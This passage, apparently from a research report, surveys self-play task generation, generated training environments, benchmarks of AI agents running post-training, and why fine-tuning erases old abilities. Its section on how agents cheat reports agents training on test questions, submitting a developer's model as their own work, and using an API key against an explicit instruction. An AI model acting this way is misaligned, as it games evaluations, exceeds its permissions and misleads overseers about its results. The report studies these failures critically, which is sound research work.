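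The coding agent is better placed than the biologist's assistant because much of its work can be replayed. Suppose it closed 2,000 tickets by June, and a third of them came with tests that failed before the fix and passed afterwards. The company could restore the code to its state before each fix and use those tests to check new attempts, which would give it about 650 practice tasks. At DeepSeek's 32 questions per step, these would last 20 steps before any repeated, compared with about 6,500 steps for DeepSeek's own questions. Twenty steps might be enough to correct a habit, but probably not to teach a new language, so the company would need to make more tasks.

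### Self-play: models that write their own problems

In self-play, a model practises against itself. AlphaGo learned from games between near-equal opponents, which kept its chance of winning close to 50%, the point at which a result is most informative. Mathematics and coding have no opponent, so researchers have one copy of the model write problems and another solve them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) traces the current line of work to Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems from 2025 that began with no human-written tasks. In Absolute Zero, the correct answer comes from running a program, while R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), models trained this way tend to improve quickly and then become unstable or collapse after a few iterations,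 because the problems drift towards being trivial or impossible.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, looked for a version that keeps working in long runs. They used a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and gave it 3,323 theorems to prove. In each round:

1. A conjecturer writes a simpler, related theorem for each one that is still unsolved.
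2. A solver makes eight attempts at every theorem, old and new, and Lean checks them.
3. A guide, which is another copy of the same starting model, scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of the harder theorems. The conjecturer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, which is zero for theorems that nobody solved and for the easiest 30%.

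After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solved in four attempts at each. This is a large gain at a fixed size, but the comparison favours the small model, which had practised on the same theorems and needed only one success in about 1,600 attempts at each. Better evidence comes from the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million attempts. Self-play had solved almost 10% of them after 8 million attempts.

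The gains still slowed, and a curve fitted to the results levels off at about 67% of the theorems, 7 percentage points above the limit for ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the guide, the conjecturer learned to write long statements joined by "or", which were hard enough to earn a reward but taught the solver little. When the researchers stopped training the conjecturer, the solver soon exhausted the kinds of problem the conjecturer could write. Bailey and colleagues suspect that for the hardest theorems the guide would also have to learn, because what makes a useful stepping stone changes as the solver improves.

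Checking was also unusually easy, because Lean can check a proof of any theorem the conjecturer writes. For the company's configuration language, the model would have to write both the task and a reliable test for it.

### Generated environments

In reinforcement learning, an environment is the world in which an agent acts, including its rules and rewards. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write whole environments as Python programs and then learn to act in them. They mention reports that large AI companies were considering spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments, so automating this work would be valuable.

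SPADE uses the same weights to design environments and to act in them. As designer, the model writes a program with a starting state, rules for what each action does and code that awards points. It also writes a hint. As agent, it plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The designer gets a higher reward when the hint makes a large difference, since this suggests that the task is possible but not yet mastered. It also gets a bonus when the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time. To keep the designer from repeating itself, each round gives it passages from a collection of 15,000 documents, along with earlier environments that were hard for the agent.

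The table gives average scores on eight mathematics, science, coding and reasoning tests that the model did not train on. The comparison runs used 400 hand-built environments.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | Hand-built environments | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE did better than the hand-built set at every size, although most of the improvement came on puzzles that resemble its games. The largest model's score rose from 45.0 to 63.3 on one set of mathematical puzzles, but by only about one point on the AIME competitions. A separate version trained models to use software tools, and they again improved most on the test structured most like the generated environments. These results are some evidence against the hope that practice in enough environments will produce an agent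 that is good at everything.

The system is fragile when parts of it are removed. Without the documents, the designer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Without either its memory or its own training, the model's average fell to 40.5, almost ten points below its starting score. A fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, raised the average only to 53.0, and progress peaked less than halfway through the run. Even in the full system, only about a third of the environments were usefully difficult by the end. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer can't write an environment more complex than its base model can express. The largest model also gained the most, so a bigger base model still helps, even though none of the models grew during training.

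*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) generates fictional worlds from fixed rules, without a language model, and trains models to search them for facts. Because the rules create every fact, the correct answers are known in advance and new tasks cost nothing to generate. The trained models also got better at searching for real information, even though the fictional worlds share no people, places or documents with the real one. This is probably because a model can't answer questions about an invented world from memory, so it has to learn to search.

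### Keeping bad tasks out

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that whether self-play collapses depends more on which tasks enter training than on the design of the reward. People usually respond to a collapse by redesigning the reward. In the paper's main experiment, a model writes short Python programs and learns to predict what they print. A gate admits a program to training only if it runs and prints the same output when run again.

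Accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% with the gate, but fell below 1% without it under every reward tested. The gate worked even when the reward ignored the true output and favoured answers that agreed with the model's other answers. Without the gate, that reward led the model to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, because doing so got the maximum reward. A reward based on the true output also failed without the gate, because the training pool filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run.

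In a tiny artificial language whose programs always print one definite number, models with a truthful reward and no gate didn't collapse, but they didn't clearly improve either. Across the experiments, a strict gate was enough to prevent collapse with every reward tested. This doesn't fully support the summary of this work in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which says that collapse is the default when either the gate or the reward fails.

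It is hard to notice when the gate lets in a small share of the programs that should have failed. When it let in 5% of them, the gap between the model's reward and its real accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but its scores on separate tests still looked normal. At 40%, accuracy on the main task had also collapsed, though this still didn't show in a broader average.

This applies to the company because some of its tests fail at random. A test that fails one time in ten will give the same result twice in a row 82% of the time, so running each test twice would miss most of the unreliable ones. The company would need more repetitions or a list of tests it doesn't trust. A strict gate also doesn't make the problems more varied. Pu and colleagues found that even the stable runs stopped improving, because the model ran out of new kinds of problem to write.

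### Practising in a simulation of the job

The "dreaming" that Patel imagines would apply the same idea to one workplace, with environments based on what the agent had seen during the week. His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had practiced for as long. It needed little real experience because it used a lot of computation instead, playing dozens of simulated games for each real step.

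*Agent-World* (2026) describes two ways to build such a simulation with a language model. The model can generate the result of each action itself, or it can write a program with its own database and rules. The program behaves consistently and can check results exactly, but someone has to specify everything in it. The model can generate results for situations nobody specified, but those results may be wrong.

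At the company, the billing service would be fairly easy to simulate, because the agent has the source code and can run a copy. The reviewer who refuses database changes without a plan for undoing them would be harder to simulate. A model could imitate her using her past comments, but the agent might learn to satisfy the imitation without satisfying the real one. The agent also couldn't practise handling a kind of outage that neither it nor its base model knows about. PhantomEnvironments suggests that an unrealistic world is good enough for practising a general skill like searching. But to teach local knowledge, a simulation has to be accurate about the details that the agent is still learning. Patel calls the idea much more speculative than his other suggestions, because the world is far harder to simulate than a board game.

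### Nesov's billion tasks

Nesov doubts that notes can give a model deep skills, but he thinks RLVR can, and cites models' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thinks the obstacle is that people still have to prepare the tasks, so models become very good at some things and stay poor at others.

He roughly estimates how many tasks a developer could use if people didn't have to write them. One gigawatt of AI computing costs about $12 billion a year, so three months of it costs $3 billion. At the token price and task size used earlier ($10 per million tokens and about 300,000 tokens per task), this buys 300 trillion tokens, enough for about a billion tasks. For comparison, SPADE's largest run on games trained on about 2,400 environments.

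Nobody has a billion different tasks, and people could never write that many. Nesov argues that if models could write most of them, developers could fill in the gaps between the skills that RLVR currently trains. He is willing to call this a "prosaic" form of recursive self-improvement, because the model would help produce its own abilities while the underlying learning algorithm stayed the same. SPADE and the Lean experiments, which are small examples of this idea, both relied on material from outside the model to keep their tasks useful. Without its documents, SPADE's designer produced repetitive tasks, and without the unsolved theorems and the guide, the Lean conjecturer's problems did not help the solver. This suggests that extra compute alone will not be enough to produce a billion different tasks.

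Nesov expects this to happen first inside a developer's training run, which already uses RLVR. There, engineers can still fix a broken environment or discard a bad batch in a largely automatic process, at least until AI agents can run the whole training pipeline. After deployment, nobody would do this for each customer, so the automation would have to be nearly complete. Sample efficiency would also matter more, because the company's agent has only its own job to learn from.

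The cost of attempts is a smaller obstacle for the company. At about $3 a task, one pass through its 650 usable tickets would cost roughly $2,000. If each attempt took a million tokens instead of 20,000, the pass would cost about $100,000, which some companies would pay for an agent that knew their systems well. But the agent would be practicing on 650 problems that it or its colleagues had already solved, and teaching it skills those problems don't cover would still require new tasks with reliable checks.

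## AI agents that run post-training themselves

In the self-play experiments, models wrote their own practice problems, but researchers still chose the training method, set up the runs and decided when to stop. The company with the coding agent probably has no one who can do this. It could hire a machine-learning engineer, or it could give an AI agent a model and a test and have it improve the model overnight. Since March 2026, researchers have had a standard way to measure how well agents do this.

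### One run from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, a named test and ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip that rents for about $3 an hour. The agent has internet access but gets no training data or starter code. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the HumanEval score of Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter base model from Google. HumanEval tests how well a model writes short Python functions from descriptions.

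The agent made a to-do list, checked the timer and tried the model on 20 problems. The model got none of them right. The agent then searched the web for coding examples and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. The script threw out any example containing one of more than 70 HumanEval function names, so that the model wouldn't train on the answers.

The agent's first training job was far too big, with two passes over 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes it was 38% done with nine hours to go, and then it timed out. An experienced engineer would have timed a few steps first and seen that the job needed almost 15 hours. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and made a single pass.

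The trained model wouldn't load at first because its folder lacked a settings file that the evaluation software expected for Gemma 3, which also handles images. The agent worked this out, downloaded the file and measured 28.7% on 150 problems. In the last hour it trained again with 30,000 examples, reached 37.3% and submitted the result. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the calls to Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

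The agent's engineering was competent apart from one serious mistake. But the starting score of 0% makes the improvement look larger than it was, because Gemma could already write some Python. PostTrainBench puts each question in a chat format that a base model hasn't learned to answer in, so part of what the agent taught Gemma was how to respond in that format.

### What agents could do in March 2026

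A full evaluation consists of 28 such runs, one for each combination of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and seven tests. The agent may use any method and almost any data, but it may not train on the test questions, change the scoring code or submit a different model. The overall average gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own post-training made less difference. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over the four base models.

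| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | Developer's post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
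| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The best agent tripled the base models' average score, but the same base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples. On most of the tests, ten hours of training did about as well as those examples or somewhat worse. Essentially all of the agent's lead over prompting with examples comes from function calling, in which a model has to turn a request into an exactly formatted command for software.

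Rank and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought that going much further would require reinforcement learning, new methods, or distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). In March, nearly every agent relied on supervised fine-tuning alone. Only the Claude agents tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and Opus 4.6 used it in 3% of its tasks.

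Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a coding agent from OpenAI, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. Another small model, SmolLM3-3B, reached 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. Developers spend thousands of GPU hours on post-training, but they want a model that can also chat, write and refuse dangerous requests, whereas the agent could devote all its time to one test. A company that needs a model for only one job might be happy with one trained this way.

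### From 23% to 54% by November

Scores rose quickly. In the version of *PostTrainBench* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the best agent already scored 27.9%. Later results come from revised versions of the benchmark, so not all the raw scores are directly comparable. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists public results for version 1.1, which kept the same models and tests. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard results from early November for version 1.2. These use one base model, Qwen3-4B, and six tests, excluding function calling. The last column below shows the agent's improvement as a share of the gap between the base model and the developer's post-trained one.

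| Version | Best general-purpose agent listed | Base model | Agent | Developer | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (March) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |
| 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5 | 36.2 | 51.1 | 66% |
| 1.2 (November) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 83% |

The newest version doesn't seem to be easier. The Chinese model Kimi K3 closed 56% of the gap on version 1.1 and 51% on version 1.2. So most of the rise since March probably comes from better agents.

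The version of Qwen3-4B that Fable 5.1 trained outscored the developer's own in writing, health advice and Python, but did much worse in competition mathematics, with 25% against 53%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It found that in published runs, an earlier version of the agent, Fable 5, used distillation only for writing and health advice. Distillation here means training the small model on a larger model's answers, and the rules allow an agent to download a larger open model to do this. This is a sensible way to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, but it would not help a company whose agent already runs on the best model available.

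### How agents cheat

Some runs raised the score without improving the model. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the agents' code, and gave any flagged run the base model's score. Among the agents added later in the project, the audit flagged training on test material 23 times. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these flags, in 84 runs.

In one blatant case, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times and explained in a code comment that this was meant to overfit the test. In a subtler case, Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, leaving the logic and test cases unchanged. Kimi K2.5 read the scoring criteria for the health test and wrote training data to match them. In another run, after its fine-tuning attempts produced only garbage, it submitted the developer's finished model as its own work.

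In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI API key for scoring creative writing and an instruction not to use it for anything else. Two and a half hours in, the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. At about seven hours, after many failed attempts, it used the key for that purpose. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then. If so, the agent didn't knowingly break the rule, but its score was still invalid.

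They also suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. But their results are mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and the audit never flagged it. In August, researchers testing newer Claude models on the same task found that some still trained on the test.

At the company, an agent told to raise the pass rate on old tickets could copy the old fixes into the training data. The model would then pass those tickets without getting any better at the configuration language. To catch this, the company would have to test the model on tickets the agent can't read.

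### Strategy lock-in

An average score doesn't show whether an agent had a good plan or carried out a mediocre one well. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to separate strategy from execution. They define strategy as the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages, and execution as everything else, including learning rates, data formatting and bug fixes.

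Suppose V\* is the best score that any strategy could reach, V\*(s₁) is the best that the agent's first strategy could reach, and V is the score it actually got. Then the shortfall has two parts:

V\* − V = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V]

Better execution doesn't remove the limits set by an agent's choice of training strategy, and agents almost never change strategy. Lim and colleagues found 74 changes of strategy among 3,557 pairs of consecutive training jobs, or 2.1%. The choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all the weights, while OpenAI's Codex began with LoRA or a similar method about 90% of the time. Even on AIME, where final scores were close to zero, no agent switched strategy more than 10.6% of the time.

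Lim and colleagues then tried to find out what the agents lacked. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, Python functions and AIME, with three runs per setting.

The agent was first given more experience to draw on, in the form of a journal of past experiments, a library of training recipes and a second agent that diagnosed each trained model. With these additions, it closed 75% of the gap to the developer's model, up from 49%. But it adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On HumanEval, it trained 14 versions in a row with supervised fine-tuning and never ran the reinforcement learning script it had written.

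This setup also used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens, so its results show how much the extra reasoning helped. In school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME, 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer.

Human advice was more effective, depending on when it came. When a reviewer persuaded the agent to put most of its AIME budget into reinforcement learning before it started, the agent carried out the new plan well and dropped a preliminary stage it found unnecessary. But it then got stuck in that plan, as it had in its own. In the last experiment, the researchers copied a run partway through and told the copy to switch to a specific alternative. With the same time remaining, the copy beat the original on all three tests, by up to 17.4 points. When they asked the agent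 to reconsider without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its existing strategy every time.

Lim and colleagues conclude that agents lack "the decision to reopen a committed strategy and try another one." The evidence that agents often lock into one strategy is strong, but the evidence that switching helps is weaker. It comes from one copied run per test, and the researchers chose both when to switch and what to switch to. An agent that switched at random might do worse than one that persisted. The agent seems to need a way to tell when a change is worthwhile, a judgment the researchers made for it in these tests.

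### Giving the agent a better procedure

Several systems try to supply this from outside the model, by giving it a fixed workflow. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets out how experienced engineers prepare data, train, evaluate and plan the next experiment, and has the agent follow the same steps. The PostTrainBench score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4, and from 12.1 to 19.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model in this setting.

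The procedures depend on one another, and removing one can lower the score more than removing all of them. On Qwen3-4B, the full system scored 32.6 and an agent with no procedures scored 26.7. Removing only the training procedure lowered the score to 20.2, and removing only evaluation or only planning also left it below 26.7. Yu and colleagues found, for example, that without the training procedure, later steps failed more often because the trained model wasn't in the location required for evaluation.

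AutoTrainess mostly improves execution, while TrainExplorer directly addresses lock-in. Before training begins, a planning agent consults a library of more than 300 research papers and lists possible strategies. Each experiment then changes only one component, such as the data filter or the training algorithm. A critic agent compares the result with the previous version and records the effect of the change. This is ordinary experimental practice, but agents often skip it. If an agent adds new data and changes a training setting in the same experiment, it can't tell which of them helped.

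Running on GLM-5.2, *TrainExplorer* scored 39.0 on version 1.1 in November 2026, while Claude Code with the same model scored 31.7. *TrainExplorer* changed strategy between 37.5% of consecutive training jobs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. These rates use a slightly different definition from that of Lim and colleagues. In a test on the smallest base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the rule about one change at a time lowered it by 3.6. Since planning contributed more, knowing about alternatives in advance seems to account for much of the improvement.

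In most of these experiments, the agent could check its progress on the test itself, so it could choose a version that scored well by chance. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ImproveAnyTask*, avoided this by letting the agent see only about 15% of each test and scoring the final model on the rest. In each round, their system looks for the weakness that loses the most points, compares published methods for fixing it by expected gain and difficulty, and tries the chosen method on a small sample before training in full. A run lasted up to 24 hours on the equivalent of eight H20 chips.

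On unseen questions across 11 tests, an agent raised the average score of Qwen3.5-4B-Base from 34.1% to 52.4%. Its result on the version that the developer had already post-trained is more relevant here, because a deployed model has also been post-trained already. The agent raised that version's average from 47.0% to 58.9% without enlarging the model, while Claude Code, with the same underlying model and budget, raised it by only 3.9 points.

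Some of that gain may have come from restoring abilities that the test conditions had suppressed. The post-trained model was tested with its "thinking" mode turned off, and it started out worse than the base model on AIME (40% against 56%) and on a coding test (11% against 20%). The agents could also use a stronger model as a teacher, which may have added to the gain.

Yao and colleagues also let one run continue for 100 hours, on a test of following precise instructions. The score rose from 66.7% to 74.5% in the first day and eventually reached 85.2%. But the fourth model was worse than the third, so the agent restarted from the third, and the eighth and last model was worse than the seventh. Longer runs can therefore keep producing gains, as long as something measures each update and discards the bad ones.

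### Training models to train models

A procedure written by people covers only the situations they anticipated. The alternative is to train the agent's own model to be better at post-training. Gao and colleagues built RSI-Dojo, a set of practice tasks for this purpose. Their software searched three years of conference papers and a public collection of tests for datasets it could turn into training tasks. It started with 547 candidates and kept 281 that ran reliably and on which a strong model clearly outperformed a weak one.

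Frontier models then attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept 324 sessions that showed good practice and ended with a better model. Fine-tuning on these sessions raised the PostTrainBench score of a 35-billion-parameter model from 13.1 to 30.0, about level with the much larger GLM-5.2 under the same conditions. Before fine-tuning, the model completed a valid training job in only 15 of 28 settings. Afterwards it did so in all 28 and improved the target model in 26.

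On a smaller version of the benchmark, the model scored 53 when the researchers selected sessions for both good practice and good results, 31 when they selected only for good practice, and 26 when they selected only for good results. Sessions on hard mathematics rarely ended in any improvement, so filtering removed nearly all of them, and the trained model stayed weak on AIME. RLVR has a similar problem with tasks that a model always fails.

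Zheng and colleagues studied which decisions an agent should learn to imitate. Their dataset, RSI-Prime, has 350 complete training runs, each of which closed more than half of the gap to the developer's model. About 8% of the decisions in these runs were still poor. For example, an agent might choose unsuitable data and recover later. Training GLM-5.3 to imitate whole runs raised its score from 36.6 to 45.6 on version 1.2. The score reached 48.2 when the researchers kept the poor decisions in the text but didn't train the model to produce them.

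Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data overlaps with HumanEval, but that test accounts for only about half a point of the 11.7-point gain. The more important uncertainty is whether this kind of training fixes lock-in, since they report better choices of data and training objective but not how often the agent revises its choices.

### Alignment failures as targets

Automated post-training can target a model's behaviour as well as its exam scores. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

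This success is broader than teaching function calling because the agents had to reduce a tendency in the model's behaviour. But each task began with a failure that could already be measured, as "well-characterized" in the title indicates. It would be harder for an agent to find such failures in a deployed model on its own.

### How far this is from a model that trains itself

In all of this work, a person specifies what the model should get better at. ImproveAnyTask comes closest to choosing its own goal because it picks which weakness to work on, but only within a test that someone has named. Nobody has written a test of fluency in the company's configuration language, so the agent would have to notice from six months of tickets that it lacked this fluency, and then work out how to measure it.

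An agent teaching a model a private language would also have to find training data. The agent that improved Gemma could search the web for coding examples, and TrainExplorer could look up methods that had worked on similar tests. For a private language, neither search would turn up much, so the agent would have to make its own practice tasks. Distillation wouldn't help much either, because no stronger model already knows the language.

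These agents also train models much smaller than the ones they run on. Gao and colleagues say they did not use their trained model to produce a better version of itself. Cost alone doesn't rule out an agent training its own model. One PostTrainBench run uses up to $30 of GPU time, and the cost of training grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the same run on a model 100 times larger might cost around $3,000. But it would need many chips working together, and these experiments used at most eight. The agent would also be changing a model that people rely on for many tasks, and PostTrainBench doesn't measure which other abilities the small models lose in training.

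Agents can therefore do much of the engineering in post-training, at least for small models and named tests, but people still choose what the model should learn. The company could already use such an agent if it had suitable weights to train. One of its engineers would write a test for the configuration language and hide part of it from the agent. It would also help for her to check on the run halfway through, because the agent probably won't abandon a failing plan unless she tells it what to try instead.

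## Why new training erases old abilities, and what prevents it

When an AI agent trains a model on a company's configuration language, the model may get worse at database queries because both skills share the same weights. The extent of the damage depends partly on the training method, but at least as much on whose answers the model trains on.

### Two tasks that share two weights

Consider a model with two weights, a and b. It takes a pair of numbers and outputs a times the first plus b times the second. Both weights start at 1. The old task is to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), which the model does correctly. The new task is to answer 6 for the input (2, 1), but the model answers 3.

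Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies, so a moves twice as far as b. With a step size of 0.1, the first update adds 0.6 to a and 0.3 to b. The new answer improves from 3 to 4.5, but the old answer goes from 2 to 2.9. By the end of training, a = 2.2 and b = 1.6, so the new answer is exactly 6 and the old one is 3.8.

After the first step, the new task's updates would raise both weights and the old task's would lower both, but training on new data alone applies only the new task's updates. Setting a = 4 and b = −2 would solve both tasks, and the model could reach those values by raising a and lowering b by equal amounts, which never changes the old answer. As in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, the model has enough capacity, but nothing in the new data would direct training to the shared solution.

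A language model has billions of weights, so it has far more of these harmless directions. What matters for the old task is how far the model's outputs drift on old inputs. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the average reward on an old task can fall by at most

B√(HD/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new models on the old task. The guarantee is weak for long answers. With 1,000 tokens and pass/fail rewards, D would have to stay below 0.00002 to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points. It is also hard to use, because nobody can measure D on everything a language model knows how to do.

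### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a substitute that needs no old data. They compared SFT with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own scored attempts. Using the same prompts for both methods, they trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small, already post-trained model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty, while the SFT runs in mathematics and chemistry copied correct solutions from stronger models. They then tested each version on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and Python, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

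With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar levels on the new task only by losing old abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers.

Across these runs, forgetting rose with the KL divergence of the trained model π from the original model π₀, measured on the *new* task:

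KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y)), summed over possible answers y and averaged over the new prompts.

This measure is large when the new model gives a low probability to answers that the original would often have given. A curve fitted to it alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the link more strictly on a small network that had learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could be right in many ways. Over roughly 500 runs per method, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and the SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%.

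In this small setting, the researchers could also work out the best possible examples for SFT, which were the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. So the protection against forgetting comes from the answers the model learns to give, and reinforcement learning is one way to find suitable ones.

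Suppose the coding agent writes command A 40% of the time, command B 10% of the time and a wrong command 50% of the time, and both A and B work. Rewarding success strengthens the commands that already worked, which moves the agent towards 80% A and 20% B. Of all the distributions that always give a working command, this is the closest to the original, with a KL divergence of 1 bit. If an engineer's examples always use B, SFT moves the agent towards 100% B, with a divergence of 3.3 bits.

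Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning finds the closest solution in this sense, but only under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. The proof also uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖π₀), although that direction predicted forgetting almost as well (93%) in the small network. They say they don't know why a shift on the new task should disrupt unrelated knowledge.

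### Why the model's own attempts do less damage

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its SFT runs trained these models on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. In the table, a gain is the improvement on the trained task, in percentage points. A loss is the average decline on other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests, so a negative loss is a slight improvement.

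| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
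| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues removed differences between GRPO and SFT one at a time. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare attempts within a group, often learned less but still forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that training only on the model's own successes worked about as well, so learning from failed attempts doesn't explain the protection. The remaining difference is that reinforcement learning is on-policy.

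The model's own answers also have to be fairly recent. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on the model's correct answers still caused severe forgetting when they collected those answers only once, before training. When they collected a new batch at the start of each pass through the data, the model matched ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. The company could do this without a full reinforcement learning system by having its agent attempt old tickets, training it on the fixes that pass the tests, and repeating the process with the updated model.

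These experiments gave weaker support to the KL explanation. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which accounts for only about 27% of the variation. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own earlier answers produced a smaller KL divergence than SFT on a larger model's answers, but more forgetting (35 points against 29). KL divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't replace tests of old abilities, which should also cover safety. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics lowered models' safety and helpfulness scores as their KL divergence from the starting model grew.

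Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of on-policy data with a simulation in which the probability distribution over a model's answers has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one near the new task. SFT moved probability away from the old peak to cover the new target, and the overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12. Reinforcement learning moved the second peak and left the old one almost unchanged, though it began to forget when the new target was very far from the second peak. When the model started with only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT because it had to move the whole peak.

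On-policy training should be fairly safe if the configuration language resembles languages the agent already knows. If the agent never writes a valid file, it needs examples from another source, and training on those is riskier for its other skills. As a compromise, *TSRL* (2026) proposes using expert examples only where the model fails, and argues that this changes the weights less than ordinary SFT. Self-distillation, another compromise, turns examples into on-policy training.

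### Forgetting in models that developers release

Both comparisons used models trained on one narrow task at a time, whereas developers usually train on broad mixtures. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with the versions they started from, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and as gained if the reverse happened. An average score hides forgetting, because a newly correct answer about one president cancels out a newly wrong answer about another.

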